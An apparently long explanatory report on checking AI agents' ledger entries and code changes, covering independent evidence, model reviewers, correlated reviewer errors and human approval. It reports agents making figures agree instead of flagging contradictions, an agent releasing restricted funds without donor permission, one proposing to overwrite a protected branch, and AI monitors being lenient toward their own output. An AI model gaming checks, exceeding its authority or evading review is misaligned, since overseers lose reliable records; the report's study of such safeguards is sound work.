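A false entry can be free of contradictions. If an agent wrongly believes that 12 monitors arrived, it will record $4,800, balance the entry and add a matching explanation. Totals calculated from the entry will repeat its error, as in the synthetic accounts of Theodoro and Theodoro. To show that such an entry is false, a check needs evidence that its author did not produce.

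A simple test of independence is whether one mistake, or one agent, could have produced both sides of a comparison. If so, their agreement proves little. The answer depends on the mistake, as two possible errors on invoice 7731 show:

| Compare the ledger entry with | Agent enters $8,400 instead of $4,800 | Supplier ships 10 monitors and bills 12 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own explanation | Probably missed | Missed |
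| The invoice | Caught | Missed |
| The purchase order | Caught | Missed |
| The supplier's monthly statement | Caught | Missed |
| The warehouse's count, at the order's price | Caught | Caught |

The middle column assumes that different software reads the document the second time, because the same model may repeat its misreading. Double entry fails the test for both errors because the agent or its software writes the debit and the credit.

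### Matching the order, the receipt and the invoice

Three-way matching compares each line of a supplier's invoice with the purchase order and the goods receipt, which is the warehouse's record of what arrived. It works because three different parties write the documents:

| Document | Written by | Monitors | Value at $400 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | The purchasing department | 12 | $4,800 |
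| Goods receipt | The warehouse | 10 | $4,000 |
| Invoice | The supplier | 12 | $4,800 |

The matching software multiplies the price on the order by the quantity received or the quantity billed, whichever is smaller. That makes 10 × $400, or $4,000, payable. The other $800 stays in dispute until the supplier sends two more monitors or reduces the bill.

Some companies hold the whole invoice instead. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a set of tests for general-purpose agents, includes a task of this kind, in which the agent has to match six invoices, list every discrepancy and post only the invoices that match fully. In one version, the warehouse corrects a receipt to exclude rejected units, so an invoice that used to match no longer does. In another, the posting tool returns only "submitted", so the agent has to check the ledger to see what happened. The scoring also checks which invoices the agent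 actually posted.

Three-way matching catches invoices that charge more than the agreed price or bill for goods that nobody ordered or that never arrived. It can also catch a second invoice for the same goods if the software subtracts the quantity already billed from the quantity received.

Matching an invoice against the purchase order and receipt misses errors in those documents. If the purchasing department agreed to $400 when the supplier's list price was $350, the order and the invoice still match. If a warehouse clerk counts 12 boxes without opening them, two could be empty. Services are harder to check because there is nothing to count, and the "receipt" for a week of legal advice is usually an employee's word that the lawyer did the work. Companies also tend to accept small differences to avoid holding up every invoice. A 2% tolerance on $4,800 would let through an overcharge of $96.

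### Bank and supplier statements

A bank reconciliation compares the cash account in the ledger with the bank's statement. Suppose the ledger shows $52,000 and the bank shows $56,000. If the company has recorded a $4,000 payment that the bank hasn't processed yet, that explains the difference. Otherwise, the company may have recorded a payment it never sent or failed to record money it received.

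Comparing the ledger with the bank statement catches payments that are missing from the ledger, entered twice or entered with the wrong amount. But if the company pays $4,800 on invoice 7731, both records will show $4,800 and the accounts will reconcile, even if it owed a different amount. The statement also arrives after the payment, so it can't stop a wrong payable from merging. It works better as a merge check on entries that record payments and receipts.

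A supplier's statement lists the invoices the supplier considers unpaid. It can expose an invoice that no agent entered, which three-way matching can't do because it starts from an invoice. It can also expose a payment that an agent credited to a different supplier.

On invoice 7731, however, the supplier's statement would support the wrong entry, $4,800, because the same billing system produced both the invoice and the statement. If an agent had correctly entered $4,000 but was instructed to make the ledger agree with the statement, it would change the entry to $4,800.

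### Asking an outside party

Auditors also write to banks, customers and suppliers to ask them to confirm what the ledger shows. The US standard for these confirmations, the PCAOB's *AS 2310*, describes them as a way to get evidence from a "knowledgeable external source". A positive request asks for a reply either way, while a negative request asks for one only if the recipient disagrees. Silence after a negative request may mean that the balance is right or that nobody read the letter, and the PCAOB does not consider such requests sufficient evidence on their own.

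It also makes the auditor responsible for choosing what to confirm, sending the requests and receiving the replies. The same rule makes sense for agents, because an agent that handles the confirmation of its own entries could skip the ones it got wrong or misreport a reply.

Confirmations seem to catch fewer errors than auditors expect. Armitage surveyed practising auditors for *Accounts Receivable Confirmation Usage And Effectiveness*, and their estimates of how often confirmations detect errors were 20 to 40 percentage points above the rates in empirical research. Caster, Elder and Janvrin (2008) reviewed that research in *A Summary of Research and Enforcement Release Evidence on Confirmation Use and Effectiveness* and concluded that confirmations can be good evidence that a customer's debt exists. They work less well when few people reply, or when those who do reply make mistakes or notice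 errors in one direction more than the other. For instance, a customer will probably object to a balance that is too high but may say nothing about one that is too low.

Electronic requests reduce some clerical problems. Caster and colleagues, in *An Exploration of Bank Confirmation Process Automation*, found that fewer than 2% of electronic bank confirmations contained errors that required a second request. Auditors were almost five times as likely as bank employees to make these errors, mostly by entering an invalid account number. The 2% figure does not measure how many wrong balances the confirmations exposed.

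The question also affects which record the supplier checks. If the company asks whether it owes $4,800, someone at the supplier will probably look at the invoice and answer yes. Asking how many monitors left the warehouse sends that person to a different record. The delivery company's record would be more independent still. Suppliers may also find narrow questions easier to answer. According to the Journal of Accountancy, some that can't confirm a whole balance will confirm a few individual transactions.

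### Account codes that no outsider sees

The supplier, the warehouse and the bank can't tell whether the company recorded the monitors as equipment or as repairs. A correct amount in the wrong account therefore passes every comparison described so far.

*Crypto Accounting Bench* found that models are particularly weak at choosing accounts. The typical task offered 569 of them. The researchers took the correct answers from entries that seven organisations had posted, without auditing them, so a model may sometimes have lost marks for a reasonable choice.

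Evidence for an account code has to come from inside the company, such as its written accounting policy, a contract or earlier entries for similar purchases. Earlier entries are the easiest to compare automatically, but they aren't independent evidence if the company has been making the same mistake for years.

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how agreement between records can mislead an agent. In one task, the agent must compare a law firm's list of costs paid on behalf of clients with the matching account in its general ledger. Muse Spark 1.1 found that both had a balance of $0.00, reported that they agreed and recommended no change to the ledger. But the firm had recorded $23,500 of outside lawyers' fees as its own expense when they belonged in the client account. Both balances omitted these fees, so their agreement was not evidence that the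 account was complete. The model had retrieved the relevant bills but never opened the document that set out which costs the firm could recover.

In another task, Claude Fable 5 released $15,000 of restricted funds because it treated a program director's report as the donor's written permission. The report may have been accurate, but the task required evidence from the donor.

Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* tested nine models on 160 tasks set at the end of a month in 10 invented companies. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, meeting 56.4% of the grading criteria. No model completed more than 2.6% of the tasks correctly in all eight attempts. The researchers chose the companies and tasks partly because three older models did badly on them, so everyday bookkeeping should be easier. The highest score is now 71.5%, but the benchmark has shrunk to 100 tasks, so the two scores are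 not directly comparable.

### Errors that carry over from month to month

A ledger's closing balances for January become its opening balances for February, so an uncaught error stays in the books. AccountingBench, which Penrose released in 2025, measured this effect using a year of financial data from a real software company. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* reports that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a human accountant's after the first month. Later in the year, overall balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

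Those models are now old. APEX-Accounting covers newer ones, but it fixes each company at a single month-end, so it can't test whether errors still build up over a year. Comparing each month's opening balances with the previous month's closing balances wouldn't reveal an error that both contain. Monthly bank statements would at least provide an outside figure for correcting the cash balance.

### When the amount is right and the documents are wrong

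A reviewer could ask an agent to cite the documents behind each entry. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models do this, using 710 bundles of invoices, contracts, bank records and other papers from invented businesses. For 480 of them, the model has to write the journal entries, cite the documents behind each one and produce a balance sheet. The other 230 contain a deliberate contradiction, such as an invoice whose lines don't add up to its total, and the model should name the contradiction and leave the balance sheet blank.

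The six models were GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok-4.3, DeepSeek Chat and Qwen 3 235B, none of which is a current frontier model. GPT-5 did best, producing an exactly correct balance sheet for 46.5% of the standard bundles.

On a smaller set of 143 bundles, 52% of Gemini 3 Flash's entries with the right accounts and amount cited the wrong documents. An entry that cited the invoice but left out a supporting contract also counted as wrong. Firmer instructions to cite carefully lowered the error rate by only 1.4 percentage points. Removing every irrelevant document lowered it by 26.4 points, which suggests the model had trouble telling similar documents apart.

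A citation shows only where the evidence is supposed to be. Merge software should open the cited document and compare its supplier, quantity and amount with those in the entry. It should also check that no required document, such as the receipt for invoice 7731, is missing.

### Making the figures agree

Models in the FinBalance tests were often better at writing entries than balance sheets. When Tumpati and colleagues used software to add up DeepSeek Chat's entries, 47.3% of the resulting balance sheets were correct, compared with 6.7% of the balance sheets the model wrote itself.

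The researchers then gave some models one chance to fix this in a revised answer. Software calculated a balance sheet from the model's entries, compared it with the one the model had reported and returned the differences. For example, it might show that the model had reported current assets of $48,500 while its entries implied $51,300. The software did not reveal any correct values.

| Model | Change in exact balance sheets | Change in contradictions correctly identified |
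|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30 to 33 points higher | 13 points lower |
| Qwen 3 235B | 30 to 33 points higher | 17 points lower |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30 to 33 points higher | 52 points lower |

The test set had only 23 contradictory bundles, so the declines amount to about 3, 4 and 12 bundles. Gemini 3 Flash's decline is small enough to be chance, but Claude Haiku 4.5's is probably too large.

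Tumpati and colleagues attribute the decline to the kind of feedback the models received. A model that had missed the contradiction on its first attempt was given a list of differences between two of its own calculations. The natural next step was to remove those differences, although the documents had no correct balance sheet. The comparison also was not independent, since the model had produced both sides, so it could expose addition errors but not a false document.

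Feedback on a mismatch in a ledger can teach an agent to make the figures agree even when they are wrong. Suppose software tells an agent that its entry for invoice 7731 is $800 more than the receipt supports. The agent could remove the difference by correcting the entry or by labeling the $800 as a delivery charge. A safer message would give the fact from the source, such as "the warehouse received 10 monitors", and let the agent answer that it can't explain the gap. For any new charge, the software should then require a document that the agent can't create or edit.

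### Whether agents notice a wrong input

Independent evidence helps only if an agent looks for it. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents question a believable but wrong result from a tool. In one example, a person mainly watches local football videos, one of which mentions blockchain-based tokens for fans. The tool should describe the person's interest as "local sports" but returns "blockchain". Nothing signals an error, so an agent may then recommend the wrong products.

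The researchers took 167 points from recorded runs of online-shopping workflows and made three versions of each. One kept the correct value, another replaced it with a plausible wrong value, and the third showed an obvious failure. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3, then continued from the same point:

| What the agent inherited | Tasks completed, from the worst model to the best |
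|---|---|
| Correct value | 71.6% to 82.7% |
| Obvious failure | 50.7% to 56.4% |
| Plausible wrong value | 27.7% to 40.3% |

The agents noticed the plausible wrong value and tried to address it in only 20.8% to 33.6% of runs, with Claude Opus 4.8 doing best. On average, they noticed 34.2% of the wrong numbers but only 9.9% of the categories that were too broad or too narrow.

Agents that noticed a problem did not always solve it. Those that then called the original tool again completed 65.5% of their tasks, compared with 38.7% for those that did not. Some agents retrieved good evidence and then ignored it. In one run, the agent recovered the correct times of comments on a live video, used them once, and then redefined the period it was supposed to examine and picked the wrong comment.

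Zhang and colleagues also asked three models to consider whether each tool result was reliable before using it. All three noticed more errors and went back to the source more often, but they completed few additional tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed no more than before. A general instruction to be careful is therefore a weak substitute for software that fetches the receipt and compares it with the record.

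The test may also have been easier than a real warehouse. The researchers changed the value in the agent's history but left the original source correct, so an agent could recover by querying it again. If a clerk had wrongly typed 12 into the receiving log, every new query would return 12. Rereading the log can catch an agent's misreading, but catching a mistake in the log itself requires a second count or the delivery company's record.

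### Repairing the stored record behind the error

Rejecting a wrong proposal does not fix what caused it. For example, an agent that has stored a note that supplier 218 always delivers in full may skip checking the receiving log for invoice 7731. Even if a merge check blocks that entry, the agent may do the same for the next invoice.

Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *StateWise*, found signs of this pattern in real use. They examined 100 sessions with coding agents and found 40 likely cases in which old information continued to guide an agent after evidence had contradicted it. Their system, StateWise, tries to find and repair the old information before the agent acts:

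1. It takes the agent's proposed action and changes or removes one stored record at a time. If the agent then proposes something different, the record mattered to the decision.
2. It checks the records that mattered. Software looks up facts that it can observe directly, and a person answers questions about preferences or intentions.
3. It corrects any wrong record and keeps the old version and the evidence for the change.
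4. The agent plans again, and a separate check examines the new action. If a record that mattered remains uncertain, the agent stops.

In the paper's example, a stored record wrongly marks a shared branch of code as unprotected, so the agent proposes to overwrite the branch's history. StateWise looks up the actual setting and corrects the record. The agent then submits its change for review instead.

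The main experiment used 150 coding tasks, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the agent, and changed one stored record in each:

| Stored record | Tasks completed correctly | Runs with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 0% |
| Wrong | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| Wrong, with StateWise | 93.3% | 0% |

Deleting the suspect record prevented most unsafe actions but did little to help the agent finish its work. StateWise also did better than the plain agent with a correct record, so some of its advantage probably comes from the extra planning and checking rather than the repair.

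Telling the agent to look up current information was much less effective. In another set of 150 tasks, the agent looked up information in 105 runs and completed 42.0% of the tasks correctly, while StateWise completed 88.7%. The agent chose what to look up, so it could easily miss the record that mattered.

The repairs also lasted. Peng and colleagues ran 32 sequences of four tasks, clearing everything between tasks except the stored records. Agents correctly completed 92.7% of the later tasks with StateWise and 1.0% without a repair.

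Each task in the main experiment had only one wrong record, and the researchers simulated the developers' answers. A company's records may contain several related errors, and its employees may give wrong answers. Accounting also offers fewer facts that software can observe directly. A coding agent can look up whether a branch is protected, but an agent checking invoice 7731 can usually look up only what the warehouse wrote down.

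## Reviewing changes with tests and other models

Unlike accountants, programmers can run their work to see whether it gives the right answer. They rely heavily on this when they check a change before it merges, and a second AI model now often does part of the review.

### How a code change reaches the main version

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a program that calculates what a company owes on an invoice. The program multiplies the price by the quantity billed, but it should use the quantity received when that is smaller.

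1. **Branch.** The agent makes the change on its own branch, so the program in daily use stays the same.
2. **Displayed difference.** The agent opens a pull request, which shows every line it added or removed, so a reviewer doesn't have to reread the whole program.
3. **Automatic tests.** A server runs the project's tests on the branch. One test might enter 12 monitors billed, 10 received and a price of $400, and pass only if the program returns $4,000.
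4. **Review.** Another person or model reads the difference and either approves it or asks for corrections.
5. **Merge queue.** Approved changes wait in line. Software combines the first one with the latest main version, runs the tests again and merges it if they pass. It then tests the second change on top of the first. A change that fails goes back to its author.

The queue exists because two changes that each pass tests on their own can fail when combined. For example, one agent might rename a function while another adds code that calls it by the old name. A queue would also catch the two orders that together overspend the $10,000 budget, because it tests the second order against a ledger that already includes the first.

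### What carries over to business records

Branches, reviews and queues work for data, but tests mostly do not. The test above is possible because somebody worked out in advance that 10 monitors at $400 come to $4,000, and every later version of the program must give that answer. But the entry for invoice 7731 records something that happened once. To write a test that expects $4,000, somebody would first have to find out how many monitors arrived, and by then the company would already know the right amount. The company can usually only check ledger entries against general rules and other documents.

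The displayed difference is also less informative for records than for code, where the changed lines often contain the mistake. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) classified known bugs by what a reviewer would need to see. The difference alone was enough for 46.1% of bugs in open-source projects and 22.8% in one large company's private code. For invoice 7731, the difference is one new balanced entry for $4,800, and nothing in it looks wrong.

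### How often changes that pass their tests are still unfit

Passing even good tests is weaker evidence than it sounds. Much of the research uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, each with tests used to judge whether a patch (a proposed code change) solves it. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 agent-written patches, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

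The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR, which evaluates AI models, therefore scaled the agents' results so that an acceptance rate of 34% counts as 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agent patches that passed the tests.

Some patches in that half broke other code or failed to solve the problem, but others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. An earlier METR study compared tests with review by METR staff, using one model and 18 tasks.

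Newer figures come from SWE-ABS, a stronger set of tests for the same 500 problems, which checks only whether the code works. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that SWE-ABS rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) counted the results for a larger group of agents and got a rejection rate of 18.6%.

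Some of these rejections are probably unfair. SWE-ABS derived its tests from each project's official fix and found that, for 53 of the 500 problems, new tests required a detail of that particular fix. Those tests were revised or removed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the same fault in ordinary tests, which programmers write to confirm one specific change. Shen and colleagues had a model compare 52 rejected patches with the original problem reports. The report clearly required the tested behaviour in only 6 cases, did not require it in 32, and was unclear in 14. The true share of faulty patches may therefore be well below a fifth.

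### How many wrong patches a model reviewer catches

Two important measures of any reviewer are recall, the share of wrong changes it catches, and false rejections, the correct changes it blocks. Shen and colleagues measured both for three Claude models on 90 agent-written patches to Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed the original tests, but 55 were wrong according to the stronger tests and a later check of the labels. The models could read the code, write tests and run them, but could not see the official fix. The researchers varied the effort setting, which controls how much work a model does before it answers.

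| Reviewer and effort | Recall on 55 wrong patches | False rejections among 35 correct patches | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 33% | 2 | $0.044 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 53% | 2 | $0.095 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high | 55% | 2 | $0.120 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, high | 51% | 3 | $0.047 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, medium | 36% | 7 | $0.004 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, high | 49% | 4 | $0.008 |

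These reviews are cheap and rarely block good work, but even the best setting lets through 45% of the wrong patches. If 16.7% of incoming patches are wrong, as SWE-ABS suggests for Django, review by Opus at high effort would leave 8.8% of accepted patches wrong.

The disputed tests affect these figures too. If a problem report didn't specify the tested behaviour, a reviewer that accepts the patch may be right. Without the 32 patches in that group, only 23 wrong patches remain, too few to show that more effort helps.

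At low effort, Opus skipped its reasoning step in 18 of 90 reviews and approved the patch in all 18, including 6 patches that were wrong. A company that logs only the verdict could not tell these approvals from careful ones.

Opus also remembered many of the official fixes from training. Given only the problem report, it reproduced 67% of the fix's changed lines that did not already appear in the report. Remembering fixes didn't make it a better reviewer. It accepted 71% of wrong patches when it relied on memory and 46% when it did not, although the patches it judged from memory may have been harder to judge.

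### Known bugs in real projects

Other benchmarks take bugs that people found and fixed, and test whether a model catches them in the change that introduced them. Yang, He and colleagues built CRBugBench this way, with 1,000 open-source tasks and 800 from a large company. Claude Opus 5 identified the bug in its first five comments in 71.9% of the open-source tasks, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, which is five months older. Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found before the merge, but only 64.2% of those found afterwards. Results on the company's private code were up to 25.5% worse.

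Reviewers had more trouble identifying the bug than finding the file that contained it. Across the six strongest models, they opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%. They spent most of their time reading and searching, and only about 8% of their steps ran code.

Security reviews produce a similar range. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight frontier models on 265 changes that had introduced real vulnerabilities into software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. Recall ranged from 32.5% to 78.1%, with Grok 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol scoring highest.

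Recall is much lower in *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), where the best systems caught about a third of known defects. Two of its three review systems could not run code or use tools, which may explain part of the difference. The results also show why a company should not judge a reviewer only by how useful its comments are. By the benchmark's standard, developers would have found 78.0% of Gemini Code Assist's comments useful, but it caught only 8.1% of the known defects.

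### Reviewing spreadsheets and accounts

Much less research has measured model reviewers on business records. Yen, Poeltl and colleagues (2026), in *MBABench*, tested one on financial spreadsheets, such as a model of a company acquisition. The reviewer, or judge, was Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers took correct workbooks for seven tasks and planted errors in them:

| Type of planted error | Example | Caught |
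|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A number with the wrong sign | 11 of 11 |
| Formula | A typed number where a formula belongs | 20 of 22 |
| Format | Inconsistent colours | 19 of 21 |

On workbooks written by AI agents, the judge agreed with human experts on 92% of 408 verdicts. It also caught an error that comparing final values would have missed. An agent had added up the wrong four quarters of revenue, but the quarters were so similar that the total still matched.

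These results look far better than those for code, but the judge was given the correct solution along with the workbook it was checking, and a merge check has no such solution. If the company had a correct ledger to compare with, simple software could reject the $4,800 entry without a model. When they had no correct solution to compare with, the better of Theodoro and Theodoro's two main agent auditors caught only 57.8% of the planted defects.

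The evidence a reviewer receives also matters. *AuditBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that models could identify errors in financial statements when they had the transaction history, but they struggled to explain the errors, cite the relevant accounting standards or complete a whole audit.

### When two reviewers miss the same errors

An obvious response to a reviewer that misses errors is to add another. How much this helps depends on whether the second one misses the same records. Let *m* be the share of wrong records that the first reviewer misses, and let *c* be the share of those that the second reviewer misses too:

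missed by both = *m* × *c*

Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of wrong records, so one reviewer would let through 200 out of 1,000. If the reviewers' errors are independent, the second also misses 20% of those 200 (*c* = 20%), and 40 get past both. If the second misses 70% of them (*c* = 70%), 140 get past both. Testing each reviewer separately would not reveal these shared errors, because each would still catch 80% of wrong records.

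Researchers often describe shared errors with a correlation, *φ*, which is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when two reviewers err on exactly the same cases. If both miss the same share *m*, then:

missed by both = *m*² + *φ* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

The 14% in the example corresponds to a correlation of 0.625. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine models that labelled the same 1,000 items. At that correlation and a miss rate of 20%, any two of the models would both miss about 10% of wrong records. This is only a rough guide, because finding wrong ledger entries is a different task from labelling those items.

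The same correlation shows how little a large panel adds. A standard formula converts *k* judges with shared errors into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective judges = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

For the nine models, this gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 of the items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

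### Programs written independently

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. One way to make critical software more reliable is to have several teams write the same program separately, then use the most common result. The method works best if the programs fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and could not discuss the project with each other.

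In a million random tests, six of the programs never failed and the other 21 each succeeded more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight failed at once. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem, and the students gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts were hardest.

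In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They collected 48 working programs from five agent systems in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Most of the faults were in two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

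Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 tests for a single program to 131 for a group of three that decided by majority. But one very bad program caused more than half of the single-program failures, and two better programs can easily outvote it. When two of the three programs shared the circle mistake, the majority gave the wrong answer, and the worst groups failed 419 tests.

### Whether a different model family helps

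The usual advice is to use a reviewer model from another company, and this reduces shared errors a little. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. After adjusting for accuracy, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies.

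Kim and colleagues found that the more accurate two models were, the more often they made the same mistake, so stronger reviewers may not solve this problem. They also had models grade other models' answers and found that a grader marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given that answer itself.

Several later studies point the same way:

- *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 3.51 independent ones. Shared errors remained when the researchers changed the model family, the style of prompt or the random starting point for training.
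- *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took 84 errors that one model had made with high confidence. Three models from other makers repeated 80 or 81 of them. Some of these may be cases where the official answer is debatable, and confident errors are not a typical sample.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by older GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Their errors had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, while those of human forecasters usually fall between 0.1 and 0.3.

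For code review, Yang, He and colleagues tested the remedy directly. They started with GPT-5.6 Sol alone, then combined three reviews from it, then combined reviews from GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They also tried asking GPT-5.6 Sol for a more comprehensive list of problems:

| Reviewer | Bugs named in the first five comments | Approximate cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| One review | 57% | $1.80 |
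| Three reviews, same model | 61% | $6.30 |
| Three reviews, different models | 60% | $6.20 |
| One review, asked to be comprehensive | 63% | $1.60 |

Using several different models worked no better than running one model several times, and a better instruction helped more than either, at a quarter of the price. Repetition may help even less when the reviewer gives only a yes-or-no verdict. When Shen and colleagues had Opus review 20 patches again at high effort, it gave the same verdict on every one.

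*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues more optimistically that agents can replace human inspection. It concedes that a model family may overlook the faults it tends to write, and proposes requiring approval from several reviewers, each allowed to answer "I don't know". Requiring every reviewer to approve can only raise recall, but it adds false rejections. Two reviewers that each block 6% of correct changes could together block almost 12%. An "I don't know" helps only if the merge software holds the change. In the security benchmark, OpenAI's Codex Security tool lowered recall by 8.3 points, mostly because it abstained.

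### Withholding the author's reasoning

An author's explanation can also mislead a reviewer. In one CRBugBench task, from the browser-testing tool Selenium, every model approved a faulty condition because the pull request and a code comment both described what the condition was supposed to do. A note on invoice 7731 that reads "12 monitors received in full" could have the same effect.

A model may be especially lenient towards its own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) describes this leniency in AI monitors and tests for it by presenting the same patch to a model either neutrally or as its own earlier output. It therefore makes sense to start each review in a new session, without the conversation that produced the proposal.

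A company should give the reviewer the original request and source documents, which explain the task, but withhold the author's argument. Shen and colleagues set up their reviewers this way, but because none of them saw the author's notes, the study doesn't show how much withholding the notes helps. They plan to test that separately.

### Deriving the record again from the sources

A company can give a second agent the source documents and have it write its own entry, rather than ask it whether the first agent's $4,800 looks right. Ordinary software then compares the two entries. Because the second agent never sees the first amount, it can't simply agree with it. This method suits business records better than code, because two correct entries should show the same supplier, quantity and amount, even though correct programs can look completely different.

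A merge check can hold any record on which two agents disagree, without deciding which entry is right. Knight and Leveson describe a similar safeguard in a Swedish railway system, which ran two separately written programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. Holding the record is safer than a majority vote, since one correct agent is enough to stop a wrong entry.

Deriving a record twice catches slips that only one agent makes, such as typing $8,400 for $4,800, but not errors that both agents make. The programs in both missile experiments were written separately from one specification, and many still contained the same mistake. The second agent also needs a source other than the supplier's invoice.

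Some fields also allow more than one reasonable answer. One agent might put the monitors under "office equipment" and another under "computer hardware", and holding every such entry would create a backlog of valid records. The company could require an exact match on supplier, quantity and amount, and list in a written policy which accounts count as equivalent.

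## Approval by people

When a merge check holds a record, a person usually decides what happens to it. A company may also require a person to approve every payment above a certain amount, or every record an agent writes. How often reviewers catch a wrong record depends heavily on what the approval screen shows and how many other records are waiting.

### What the approver sees

| Approval | What the approver confirms | What the screen usually shows | What it may leave out |
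|---|---|---|---|
| Pull request | The change solves the problem and breaks nothing else | Changed lines, the author's description, test results | Other code that depends on the changed lines |
| Payment approved by a second person | The company owes this amount to this supplier | Supplier, amount, due date, invoice | The warehouse's receipt |
| AI-drafted medical note | The note matches the consultation | The finished draft | The conversation itself |

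A clinician can check a draft note against their memory of the consultation before signing it, but the manager who approves $4,800 for invoice 7731 didn't count the monitors and has no such memory to rely on. Segregation of duties requires a second person to approve the payment, but it doesn't give that person any evidence for checking the invoice.

Official guidance sets a high standard for signing a record. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of guidance on AI note-taking, quotes one document's instruction that clinicians confirm the information is "true, accurate, and complete". Completeness is especially hard to confirm from a draft, because nothing on the page shows that an allergy is missing.

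Agents also ask people to approve single actions, such as running a command. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) treats this as a separate task from reviewing code, because the effects of an action may never appear in the code. Similarly, if an agent emails a supplier while it drafts a ledger entry, an approver who reads only the entry will not know about the email.

### How many errors people catch

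In August 2026 Anthropic made automated approval the default for most users of Claude Code, its coding agent, partly because of a test in which people did badly. According to the website Hyrax, testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automated classifier stopped 937 of them (89%).

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approval prompts show the command but not what it will do to the user's files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. Ledger entries may be easier for people to judge because they show the change itself, although an entry for $4,800 can look routine even when the amount is wrong.

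Clinicians seem to catch far more errors in some kinds of notes. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a misheard word often turns a sentence into nonsense, so it is easier to spot than a fluent sentence about something that never happened.

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the note. The scribes produced 565 notes from 142 recorded or scripted consultations. Models searched the notes for errors, and two models from different companies then tried to refute each suspected error. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. Two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. In one call, the clinician said aloud that an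 examination wasn't possible, but the note still had an examination section describing the patient's rash.

The 31.3% comes from drafts, so it measures the errors clinicians would have to catch rather than those left after their review. The figure also depends on what counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues gave one model a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. A company that wants to compare two approvers should first decide what both must reject.

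Surveys suggest that clinicians vary in how much they check AI-generated records. Of the 141 British general practitioners in *Ambient AI in primary care* who used AI scribes, 41% said they corrected nearly all of the generated documentation, while 16% said they corrected 10% or less. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) report that 56 regular users of generative AI at a Romanian hospital estimated checking an average of 70.3% of drafts line by line. Those who trusted the tools more checked less, and 36 of the 56 had come across an error that could have affected a patient.

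Clinicians can't report errors they never noticed, so neither survey shows how many remained. Counting edits also misses unnoticed errors. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that AI-drafted replies to patients almost always needed editing before clinicians sent them. An edit is evidence that someone read the message, but it may still contain another mistake.

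### Following a wrong suggestion

An approver who sees the agent's answer first may judge the evidence differently. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

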